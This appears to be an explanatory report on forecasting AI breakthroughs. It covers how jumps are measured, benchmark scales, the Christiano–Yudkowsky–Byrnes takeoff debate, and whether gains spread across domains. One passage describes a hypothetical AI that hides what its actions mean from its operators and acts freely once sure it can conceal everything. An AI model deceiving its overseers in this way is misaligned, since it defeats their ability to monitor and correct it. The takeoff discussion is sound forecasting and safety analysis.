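# Forecasting breakthroughs in AI: how sudden they are and whether they stay within one domain

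## What counts as a breakthrough, and how its size is measured

Breakthrough forecasts in artificial intelligence are predictions that one discovery will sharply change what machines can do, either in a single field such as robotics, mathematics or biology, or in AI as a whole. Most of these forecasts depend on how often technical progress moves in leaps and whether a leap in one field also advances others. People disagree about both questions, and they can't settle either without first agreeing on what counts as a leap and how large it has to be.

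"Will one new training method transform robotics by the end of 2030?" is a typical forecasting question, but two people could give opposite answers, watch the same events, and both claim to have been right. The question doesn't specify a measure, which could be the share of chores a robot finishes in a kitchen it has never seen, the cost of an hour of robot labour, or the number of robots at work. These need not move together. The domain is also vague, since "robotics" covers both welding arms on a car line and machines that fold laundry. Nor does the question define how large a change would count as "transform", or whether the deadline applies to a research paper, a demonstration or a product that people buy, which may appear years apart.

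The same problem arises with older technologies. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, which describes how the research group looks for sudden progress in the history of technology, lists eight measures that a new cotton gin might improve. They include cotton ginned per minute under perfect laboratory conditions, cotton ginned per worker per day by real users, worker injuries and the value of cotton. A new gin could double the amount ginned per minute in the laboratory without changing the value of cotton.

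A robotics question that people could settle might be whether any robot will complete 80% of a fixed list of kitchen tasks in unfamiliar homes by 31 December 2030, if the current trend points to 40%. (These numbers are only illustrative.) The size of the claimed breakthrough is the 40-point gap, though someone would still have to show that one method produced it.

### Terms

In this report, a domain is a family of tasks with its own measure of performance, such as competition mathematics, protein structure prediction or driving. An insight is a new idea or method, rather than more money, data or computing power applied to known methods. A jump, which AI Impacts calls a discontinuity, is a single advance that puts a measure well ahead of its earlier trend. A rate change is a lasting change in how fast the measure improves, with or without a jump at the start. A breakthrough is an insight or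 result that people credit with a jump or a rate change, whether or not either occurred.

A jump in performance and a change in the rate of progress can happen separately or together. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it did not start a faster trend, and roughly forty years passed before anyone built a larger one. For land speed records, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found no jump worth more than ten years of progress when it treated all the records as one linear trend, yet the pace rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year around the arrival of jet-propelled cars. High-temperature superconductors brought both a jump worth 140 years of progress in 1987 and a faster rate afterward, 5.7 degrees a year compared with 0.41 before. A forecaster who expects "a breakthrough" should say which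 of these patterns is meant, because they imply very different levels of performance ten years later.

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its outputs. Computing power is the amount of calculation used in training, and developers can buy more of it without having any new ideas. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes the behavior that earned a reward more likely. Reasoning models, which appeared from late 2024, are language models trained largely this way to write out long reasoning before they answer. Often a program checks the answer and gives the reward, as with a mathematical result or a software test. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, usually the percentage solved.

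People use "aha moment" loosely to mean a breakthrough in a field. They also use it for a visible change of approach partway through a model's written reasoning, often after a phrase like "Wait". A model can have many of these moments without a breakthrough in its field. The second use borrows from psychology, where insight means an abrupt restructuring of a problem, as in the classic case of Wolfgang Köhler's chimpanzees, who stacked boxes to reach bananas.

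A model can change its approach while working on a problem without becoming more accurate. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, 2026) sets three conditions for a true aha moment on a given problem: earlier saved versions of the model failed on it, those versions rarely changed approach while trying, and in the version under test, answers that contain a change of approach are right more often than its answers overall. Across more than a million answers from small Qwen and Llama models, on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles, about 6.3% contained a change of approach, and those answers were generally less accurate. However, telling a model to reconsider when it was unsure raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points on a set of 500 mathematics problems.

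*Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) reports a more favourable result. On hard problems, a model that shows the behaviour gets stuck in repetition less often than one that does not. Both results can be true because one compares answers from the same model and the other compares different models. The largest model d'Aliberti and Ribeiro trained had about 8 billion parameters, so their result may not apply to the largest systems.

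### Counting a jump in years

AI Impacts measures the size of a jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. The researchers choose a measure and collect its record values over time. At each new record, they decide what trend the earlier data follow, usually linear (the same amount added every year) or exponential (the same percentage added every year), and calculate the average rate between two earlier points. They divide the new progress by that rate to get the number of years the trend would have needed, then subtract the years that actually passed.

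In an example from AI Impacts, a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. Five years later, a new device raises it to 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. Because the elapsed years are subtracted, a measure that stands still for a century and then makes up the century's expected progress all at once counts as no jump under this method.

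AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it equals at least a hundred. It calls a jump "robust" if a researcher also judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the departure to be meaningful. Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust, in a set of 38 trends that the group had chosen partly because they looked jumpy. When a measure takes two fast steps in a row, the researchers normally account for the change in rate by starting a new, steeper trend at the next point. They need at least two earlier points to establish a trend, which is a problem for many AI benchmarks because they are so new.

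Nuclear weapons are the standard example of a breakthrough. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) measures explosives by their relative effectiveness, the weight of TNT needed to match one unit of weight of the explosive. This rose from around 0.5 to around 2 over about a thousand years, then jumped to about 4,500 in 1945.

On an exponential trend, the fourfold rise over a thousand years is two doublings, or one every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about 11.1 more doublings, so the bomb equaled roughly 5,600 years of progress. On a linear trend, the old rate was 1.5 units per thousand years, and the remaining 4,498 units would have taken about 3 million years. Assuming a linear trend instead of an exponential one therefore increases the jump's measured size more than 500 times on the same data.

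These calculations use Grace's round figures. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses a fuller list of explosives and gets about 7,000 years assuming an exponential trend. For a linear trend, or an exponential that leaves out the early gunpowder point, it gives only a lower bound of three thousand years, and 3 million is well above that. The jump was clearly enormous, but its size in years is much less reliable.

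The choice of curve affects whether the *Great Eastern* counts as a breakthrough, as well as the size of the jump. If ship size was growing linearly or exponentially, the ship was around 400 years ahead of its time. But warship sizes had been following something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that steepens until it reaches infinity at a definite date, here the late 1860s. Grace finds a jump of only 11 to 13 years relative to that curve. The jump could hardly have been larger, since only about that much time remained before the curve reached infinity. Anyone who picks the curve after seeing the new data point can get nearly any answer, so forecasters should specify the curve in advance.

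Grace lists four features of the nuclear case that may help explain why it was so abrupt. The weapons used fission, a newly discovered physical phenomenon that releases far more energy per kilogram than any chemical reaction. Investment was massive, about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Physicists realized late that a bomb was possible, when it was already worth building at huge scale. Finally, a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, so the mechanism has a threshold.

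The threshold for a chain reaction probably explains the least about the jump in explosive power, although it is the feature people usually cite. AI Impacts attributes the size of the jump to the gap between chemical and nuclear energies rather than to the chain reaction. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) adds that when writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky compare AI with nuclear physics, they are referring instead to how quickly a single nuclear pile goes from inert to highly reactive. That claim is about one system as its builders add material to it, so the history of explosives is not evidence for or against it.

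It is also hard to separate the roles of insight and money in the development of the atomic bomb. Physicists mostly came to think a bomb was plausible from about 1939, according to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, and within a few years the United States had spent roughly 1% of a year's GDP on building some. The spending may have produced the jump, or the United States may have spent the money because physicists already expected the jump.

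### Narrow and broad measures

Explosive power per kilogram is a narrow measure, because armies also care what a given amount of destruction costs. The evidence on cost is thin, but it doesn't suggest a sudden gain in 1945. In 2014 dollars, AI Impacts puts TNT in 1920 at about $10,500 per ton and an early atomic bomb at about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 once the cost of the Manhattan Project is spread over the nine bombs built by 1946. The TNT price leaves out the rest of the bomb, which makes conventional weapons look cheaper than they were. The gain came later, and *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, which compares costs per death with those of firebombing, puts nuclear weapons at about ten times cheaper by 1950.

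AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* offers a plausible reason why the broad measure would be smoother. People search hardest for improvements in whatever they care about most, and there are usually plenty of small ones to find, so progress comes in many small steps. A measure that few people are working on can stay flat for a long time and then jump when somebody has a reason to improve it. Grace's figures fit this explanation. The 16 trends that tracked one feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, against 0.7 for the other 22.

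A measure can be narrow in a way that is easy to miss. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was a jump of about 2,000 years of progress in the time needed to send a 140-character message. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been quicker for messages over about 1,400 words.

Broad measures are not always smoother than narrow ones, though. Aeroplanes improved gradually in speed and range from 1903, but none could compete for the fastest Atlantic crossing until one could fly the 1,600 or so miles without stopping. When Alcock and Brown did so in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liners, so years of gradual improvement appeared in the record as a single jump. Grace thinks that someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted the similar jump that came with intercontinental missiles. It seems sensible to check for steady trends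 behind a leap in AI, too, before treating it as unforeseeable.

Most claims that AI will "transform biology" or "solve mathematics" are about broad measures, such as the cost of a new drug or the rate at which mathematicians settle questions they care about. The evidence for these claims is usually narrow, very often a single benchmark.

### Reading a benchmark percentage

A percentage adds a distortion of its own, because it cannot go below 0 or above 100. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the relation between a model's capability and its score with an S-shaped curve:

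score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the score is 50%. The slope α is high when the benchmark's tasks are about equally hard.

Suppose capability rises in perfectly even steps of one unit, with a slope of 1. Starting well below the benchmark's difficulty, the score goes 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95%. It looks like a slow start, a surge and a stall, though nothing about the progress changed. With a slope of 3, two such steps take a model from 5% to 95%, and an observer who saw only those scores might well announce a breakthrough. (Whether this sort of effect explains the sudden abilities of language models is a dispute of its own.)

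A benchmark can also hide real progress at the ends of its scale. GPT-2 was much more capable than GPT, but both of these early language models would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On a four-option multiple-choice test, guessing gives a score of 25%, and faulty questions can keep even an excellent model below 100%.

The measured size of a breakthrough also depends on the choice of tasks. FrontierMath has 300 problems in its main set, so a rise of 20 percentage points means 60 more solved. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* points out that this could reflect a real acceleration in mathematical ability, or 60 similar problems that all required one previously missing skill. Distinguishing the two requires looking at which problems were newly solved.

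Pooling many benchmarks helps with some of this. Ho and colleagues fitted their curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which gives each model one capability number. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), run by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses the same approach with continuing updates. The pooled scale covers a much wider range of capability than any single test, so jumps on it can be measured in years of progress. The best models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A model 1.1 units above the previous best would therefore represent about two years of progress, or anywhere from 1.6 to 2.4, before subtracting the time elapsed since the previous best.

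Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that the units are partly an assumption. Under the S-curve, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and going from 27% to 88% counts as three, but other curves can also fit the scores. He grants that a different curve would leave the broad picture much the same. He worries more that people design new benchmarks to tell current models apart, so the measure keeps changing along with the models. This is a good reason to distrust small differences between pooled scores, but a weaker reason to ignore a gap of two years.

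His sharpest example uses the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If every minute counts equally, that update was a bigger advance than all AI progress up to and including Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, the advance was about 1.3. Ho and colleagues' trend corresponds to a doubling roughly every five months, so the update was equivalent to six or seven months of progress. The two models came out less than three months apart, so the jump was around four months beyond the trend, with wide error bars because METR's measurements are least certain for the longest tasks. That is below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, so forecasters will usually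 need to state the size of a claimed jump in AI in months.

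## Two views on whether one insight can transform a field

Researchers disagree about how suddenly AI as a whole will advance. Some expect one missing idea to take machines from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within a couple of years, or much less. Others expect AI to become just as powerful, but through a series of versions that each do somewhat more than the last. Both camps call this transition "takeoff", and they have argued about its speed since at least 2008, when the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson.

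Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, set out the gradual view in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. Yudkowsky answered it section by section in September 2021, and the two then argued about it in a long chat. MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, published the transcript along with several others. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how AI built on the brain's principles might work, made a more recent case for the sudden view in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). "Foom" is slang for an AI's very rapid rise in ability.

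### What the two sides expect

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano defines a gradual takeoff by economic output. He predicts that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with the roughly 3% he takes as normal. AI would therefore be visibly changing the world well before it reached its full power. Christiano also admits that he doesn't really understand the fast view.

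The gradual change Christiano describes could still be fast. In the chat, he imagines AI having doubled the speed of the whole field of AI research. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, the entire series would fit into a year.

Yudkowsky expects ordinary economic growth of about 5% a year, followed by an AI that kills everyone almost at once. He thinks earlier systems will do little for the economy because regulation and slow adoption hold back most of what they could contribute. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time if permission to sell it takes years.

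Byrnes also expects a sudden takeoff, but from a different, more brain-like kind of AI. He thinks large language models will never reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. In 2025 he put the new kind of AI at probably 5 to 25 years away, and he expects it to go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence in two years at most, possibly immediately. By his own estimate, more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance disagree with him about language models and treat them as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. He kept to his view in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, which the interviewer arranged after being surprised by how capable Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code had become.

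### The missing ingredient

*Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the sudden scenario as one in which one key insight turns "mere brute-force pattern matchers" into "true intelligence". The main evidence for such an insight is the human brain. Chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery as humans but have had almost none of the same effect on the world. Few genetic changes separate the two species, yet humans can build nuclear power plants, which require physics and metallurgy that natural selection never tested their brains on.

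Yudkowsky infers that, for some possible mind designs, a small change brings a large gain in many abilities at once. By his account, his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* uses historical cases like this one to set a lower bound on how much ability a given amount of improvement can yield. MIRI's index of the dialogues lists a related argument, that gradualism predicts too little variation between individual people.

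Byrnes bases his case on the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as more or less one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in a fairly small genome, so he concludes that the algorithm can't be very complicated. People invented farming, science and rockets using that one design, without modification. Nobody has a theory of the cortex that reproduces what it does, so he thinks that an important learning algorithm is still undiscovered.

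Christiano replies that evolution improved reproductive success step by step, and the ability to build power plants came as a by-product. By-products can change very quickly, in technology as well as in nature. AI developers, by contrast, aim directly at usefulness, so if generality is valuable they will accept a slower or more expensive system to get it. He therefore expects the first general systems to be weak.

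Yudkowsky calls this last step very plausible but disputes what follows from it. The gradual view requires several years between the first general system and one that can overwhelm everybody. Nothing in the argument shows that the gap would be that long, and somebody might respond to an exciting early result by giving the system a hundred times more computing power. The first general AI could also have skills that no early human had, such as writing code and doing exact arithmetic.

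The comparison between humans and chimpanzees shows that a widely useful ingredient is possible. It is much weaker evidence about how developers would find one, because it is a single case and nobody was rewarding partial success.

### Small differences with large effects

Christiano's basic argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, and that it will have almost as large an effect. Yudkowsky more or less accepts the first claim but rejects the second. In his view, a system can contain 19 of the 20 ideas it needs and still have far less than 95% of the effect. He asks where to find the earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value, or the currency that preceded Bitcoin by a year and carried a tenth of its transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer,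 but these did not fly at a fifth of its speed.

Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear pile. Each neutron leads on average to k new ones, so n rounds multiply the number of neutrons by kⁿ. If a pile starts with a million neutrons, after 10,000 rounds it has about 45 if k is 0.999 and about 22 billion if k is 1.001. A small difference in k around 1 therefore determines whether the reaction dies out or runs away. Yudkowsky thinks AI systems that improve AI could behave in the same way, with each improvement leading to slightly less than one further improvement until some minor change raises that to slightly more than one.

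Christiano answers that human researchers are already improving AI, so the total rate of progress is their contribution plus the machines'. Suppose, for illustration, that people contribute 100 units a year throughout, while AI contributes 1 unit in the first year and doubles that annually. The yearly totals are 101, 102, 104, 108, 116, 132, 164, 228 and 356. AI overtakes people in the eighth year, and progress speeds up sharply around then, but there is no leap. For AI to overtake people overnight, its contribution would have to be doubling within hours while it was still smaller than theirs, and Christiano sees no reason to expect that.

 

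Christiano's reply works when machines begin by helping a little and researchers accept the help. He thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI in AI research, or can't, for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then one day start using it. The reply doesn't apply to Byrnes's argument, because the takeoff he describes doesn't depend on self-improvement. He argues that by the time an AI can do excellent AI research, it already has the general ability that matters, and further self-improvement only shortens a period that would be short anyway.

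Some thresholds depend on an AI's circumstances rather than its design. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that can hide 95% of what its actions mean from its operators has good reason to do nothing suspicious, while an AI that is certain it can hide everything is free to act. A rise of five percentage points in the measured ability would completely change the AI's behaviour, and nobody could predict that change from a graph of the ability.

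### Whether people have already taken the easy gains

Christiano also argues that when many well-funded teams work on something valuable, they soon make the easy, large improvements, leaving only harder, smaller ones. He would be surprised if research produced something worth far more than the money spent on it, although a tenfold return in a case picked for its success would not surprise him. Grace's historical averages for single product features fit this argument.

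Large jumps should then turn up mostly in neglected places. The two men disagree about whether AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading human Go players, was such a case. Yudkowsky points out that it broke the trend in Go with very little new technology. Christiano thinks the trend broke because a large laboratory took on a problem where individual programmers had been setting the records, and he estimates the jump at a few years of progress. That would be large for AI, though still below AI Impacts' threshold. In a discussion with Yudkowsky and Cotra later that month, Christiano asked whether the arrival of neural networks would even stand out on a graph of chess programs' strength over time.

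A project can also fail until somebody supplies a missing trick. Yudkowsky's example is batch normalisation, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train. Christiano agrees that this will happen all the time to individual projects, but not to the best system in the world, whose builders have already found the easy tricks. A newcomer with a faster-improving method could still overtake the leaders, but he bets that its first version will be slightly worse than what exists rather than a big leap ahead. He would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending on AI went from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year.

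However, people can overlook good ideas for a long time. Byrnes cites wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, all of which could arguably have come much earlier. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers with a $1 million prize for a proof. It may have a short, elegant proof, even though many people have tried and failed to find one.

These examples don't all support his view equally well. Christiano could accept the suitcase and the bat, since neither had attracted a large research effort. The Riemann hypothesis is closer to AI in the amount of research it has attracted, but nobody has solved it, so it shows that hard problems can remain unsolved despite much effort, not that they are solved suddenly.

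Byrnes has a better explanation of why investors might miss the right idea in AI. Language models learn by imitating human text, which gives them useful abilities quickly. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Few people would notice or pay for such a system until it could do something that language models can't, and by then most of the hard work would be done. Yudkowsky similarly suggests that a board might spend $100 million on a larger version of one AI after seeing its results, but not on a larger version of a slightly worse one. If so, a late rush of investment would cause part of the jump.

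In a reply to Byrnes's post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that the new method would stay useless for so long. He argues that developers could combine an early, inefficient version with language models, or train it partly by imitation, and get useful results sooner. Byrnes guesses that training a human-level AI will eventually take about one gaming graphics card. Greenblatt expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on such a card, someone will use a far larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research.

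### One core or many parts

In the 2008 debate, Hanson put more weight on how many separate parts a capable system needs. As Yudkowsky describes it, Hanson expected abilities to be specific to domains, progress on problems like Go to be smooth, and rivals to follow closely behind any leader. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that all this had been refuted by AlphaGo, the language model GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. Both the summary and the verdict come from Hanson's opponent, and Hanson has since used citation data to argue that AI research is no lumpier than other fields.

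Manufacturing is the clearest example of the reasoning from many parts. A factory improves through many small changes, none of which can improve the whole by much. Yudkowsky agrees that competitive industries work this way, with small innovations adding up to perhaps 10% better performance a year, but he denies that intelligence works the same way.

One of his examples, AlphaFold 2, fits his view poorly. He offers it as a case of "secret sauce", but he describes it as a combination of many pieces, most with precedents elsewhere in the field, that only DeepMind knew how to put together. A field can therefore advance suddenly by combining many mostly familiar pieces, so a sudden advance is not by itself evidence that one idea caused it.

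Greenblatt adds that a simple idea can take a long time to make work. He thinks a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, even though they took many years of research to develop. He also questions Byrnes's conclusion from AlphaZero that getting from human level to far beyond it takes very little extra work. He roughly estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power raised AlphaZero's strength by two to four standard deviations of human playing ability. At that rate, going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times more computing power.

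For AI that matches top humans more generally, Greenblatt expects only about 1.2 standard deviations of progress per tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, covering the same 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times more computing power. However, one version of AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program, went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human to better than the best between hours 15 and 40 of a single training run. Greenblatt warns that progress within one run can look misleadingly fast, and Go programs as a group took many years to pass through the human range.

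Byrnes's strongest reply is to ask what would slow a takeoff down. He argues that developers can easily add speed, scale and extra copies, so none of those can be the limit. A smooth takeoff would need some other obstacle that lets the system do impressive work but keeps it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think of one, though that is weak evidence when nobody has built the system yet. Greenblatt proposes computing efficiency, since early versions might need a thousand times more computation than a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, and closing that gap would take a while.

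### Who chooses the measure

Yudkowsky complains that gradualists can always find something continuous in hindsight. The first nuclear pile to sustain a chain reaction could almost do so an hour earlier, so a worse version did come first, but nobody got useful warning from it. He says that whatever happens with AI, somebody will find earlier systems that seem to lead up to it. The *Great Eastern* shows that this worry is reasonable.

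Christiano proposed measures in advance, including playing strength in Go per year or per research dollar, the computing power needed for a fixed task, and revenue. Yudkowsky doubted that any of these captured real progress in AI and asked what would go on the vertical axis of a graph. He felt that the field had moved faster in 2015–2017 than in 2018–2020, but conceded that he couldn't say what had moved.

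*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects to using world output, Christiano's main measure, to define how fast takeoff is. World output can hide a jump in AI capability. Suppose AI makes half of what people buy ten times cheaper, so that a $100 basket of goods costs $55. If a vastly more capable AI made the same half ten thousand times cheaper, the basket would still cost just over $50.

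Christiano has a complaint in return. If the sudden view allows jumps anywhere and forbids nothing, its supporters can count every surprise in their favour and ignore the uneventful years. He predicted that the income from Codex, OpenAI's coding model of 2021, would start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised by five years of stagnation or by a massive leap within two. A forecast that fits both outcomes can't gain support from either. (The two did later find a real disagreement, over how soon AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.)

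Judging whether an advance was sudden requires knowing the earlier trend. In his later exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky suggested that EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari games from 100,000 frames of play, would falsify Christiano's view if the claim was true. But he had trouble working out how many frames its predecessor, MuZero, would have needed, and without that number nobody can tell how large the jump was.

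### The facts in dispute

Byrnes agrees with Christiano that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, but he thinks the human brain is a good enough reason to expect AI to be an exception. Yudkowsky lists jumps such as powered flight, fission weapons and AlphaFold 2, but a list of jumps can't show how many technologies improved without one. Yudkowsky, in turn, says Christiano's essay treats smooth progress as normal without naming examples of it. To settle how common jumps are, someone would have to count them across technologies that weren't chosen for having them.

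They also disagree about how much of progress comes from a few ideas. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) describes two schools of thought. In the first, developers quickly get close to the best efficiency that a given approach allows. In the second, they find a very large number of improvements over thousands of person-years, which together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude. Byrnes leans towards the first, which he loosely associates with Christiano. It supports a sudden takeoff after a change of approach, since a new method would soon work about as well as it ever could. He treats the transformer design as an important exception, and estimates that other changes to the core learning algorithm have probably made training less than ten times more efficient since 2018. He thinks these modest gains favour the first school, but he doesn't consider the evidence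 very strong and says he has no experience training such models.

The two views differ most on how much warning there would be. Byrnes guesses that it will take 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from the first impressive brain-like system to superintelligence, whereas he reads the *AI 2027* scenario as implying millions. A team of thirty could do 30 person-years of research in one year. He doesn't rule out a single training run going all the way to superintelligence, perhaps within a week. Until shortly before then, he expects the method to look like probabilistic programming does today, with a few benchmark wins, some niche uses and a small group of enthusiasts. Many methods that never produce a breakthrough look like that too, so even a forecaster who knew what to watch for would struggle to pick out the right one.

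## Two views on whether a jump stays within one domain

A jump in one domain doesn't always reach the others. A training method that makes a model much better at competition mathematics might also improve its programming and medical advice, or might change neither. Some researchers expect each domain to advance at its own pace, while others expect most domains to improve together. In a mixed view, every domain gains from a shared base, and some gain more from work aimed at them.

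Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes the two extremes as possible worlds. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers can't improve it at one without improving it at the others. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers must work on each one, which they do because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would rise together in both worlds.

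### Why domains might improve separately

On the local view, domains differ in how much data exists, how easily answers can be checked, how much experiments cost and how much effort people put in, so one domain can advance suddenly while another makes little progress.

Email shows how missing data can hold a model back, as Ho (2025) argues in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*. Language models write fluent emails in seconds. However, a useful reply about a project may depend on what two colleagues said in person and on what the sender prefers, and often nobody has recorded either. Ho also cites a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu, who applied the idea of a time horizon to chess. It gives computers of the early 1990s a horizon of hours or days, although no program of that period could do an ordinary office job. (The calculation relies on a speculative link between playing strength and thinking time.)

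Experiments also take far longer in some domains than in others. A programmer can test an idea in seconds, but a trial of a new diet takes years. The AI researcher Jason Wei says in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that this difference in speed is why the digital world has progressed so much faster than the physical one.

Developers also choose which domains to spend money on. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with built-in scoring. This spending does not directly benefit domains for which nobody builds such tasks.

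Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, says the company's voice mode fumbles simple questions, while its best coding model can spend an hour reorganising a large codebase. He attributes the coding model's progress partly to rewards that a program can check. But Willison, who quotes him, points out that the voice mode runs on a much older model, so the gap reflects the model's age as well as the domain.

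### How a program can grade a million attempts

Suppose a developer has 20,000 mathematics problems with known answers, and the model makes 50 attempts at each. A program checks each final answer against the answer key and scores it 1 if it matches and 0 otherwise. Training makes the reasoning in successful attempts more likely, and the improved model then attempts the next batch of problems. By the end, the program has graded a million attempts at almost no cost. A person who spent five minutes on each would need about 83,000 hours, or roughly 40 working years.

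Nobody has to mark the reasoning, but a lucky guess then earns the same reward as a sound argument. For code, the program runs each attempt in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and checks whether it passes a set of tests, as *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) describes. For proofs, *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) points to Lean, software that checks formal proofs. Tests for code are less reliable than mathematical answers. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) notes that a buggy program can pass a short list of tests and a correct one can fail because of its formatting.

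Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), says a model can practise a task if it can restart from the same point, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic reward for each. Nursing meets none of these conditions. A model can't try 50 ways of handling the same week with the same patient. The result may take weeks to appear and depends on the illness and the doctors as well as the nursing, and a bad attempt hurts the patient. Management has similar problems. A company reorganises a department once, and a year later its managers may still disagree about whether it worked.

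A simulation could avoid some of this, but the simulated patients or staff would have to behave like real ones. One reader of Redwood Research's blog asks whether practice for month-long work would have to last a month, which would make every attempt very expensive.

Some parts of nursing are easy to check, such as dose calculations and multiple-choice exams. A model could therefore get top marks in a nursing exam without becoming much better at nursing, and anyone who measured progress by the exam would report a breakthrough across nursing.

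Wei proposes, as a "verifier's law", that AI is easier to train on tasks that are easier to check. He expects AI to solve any solvable problem within a few years if people agree on what a good answer is and a program can check many answers quickly, reliably and on a graded scale. His evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he says it would be hard for a benchmark without these features to become popular, so we can learn little from this record about how AI does on tasks that are hard to check.

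People can make a domain easier to check, which is a serious problem for the local view. They can write an answer key or a set of tests, or train a second model, called a reward model, to grade answers that have no single correct form. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that training on ordinary chat requests with a reward model improved performance in mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics with exact checking. The experiment used small models, but if the result holds for larger ones, exact checking matters less than Wei suggests.

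Supporters of the local view can reply that, in the same experiment, gains on open-ended tasks levelled off when an exact checker supplied the reward, whatever requests the model practised on. A method that depends on checkable answers might therefore transform mathematics and do much less for management. Reward models also pick up the biases of the people whose preferences they learn from, and training against these models can make those biases worse. O'Reilly suggests that checking may be harder than training the language models.

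### Why one method might lift every domain

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the classic statement of the general view. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. In chess, a program using massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program in human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

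These examples show that one method can work in many domains, which is different from showing that a skill learned in one domain helps in another. They are also little help in predicting when a method will succeed in a new domain. By Sutton's account, Go followed the pattern of chess 20 years later. Someone who saw the chess result could have correctly predicted which approach would win at Go but been wrong about the date by decades.

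Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes the stronger claim that skills carry over from one domain to another. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*, he compares two early OpenAI language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of text, mostly fan fiction as he remembers it, and getting better at that text improved it little on other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad collection of web pages and began to generalise. Given a list of house sizes and prices it had not seen before, it could continue the pattern, in effect a rough statistical regression.

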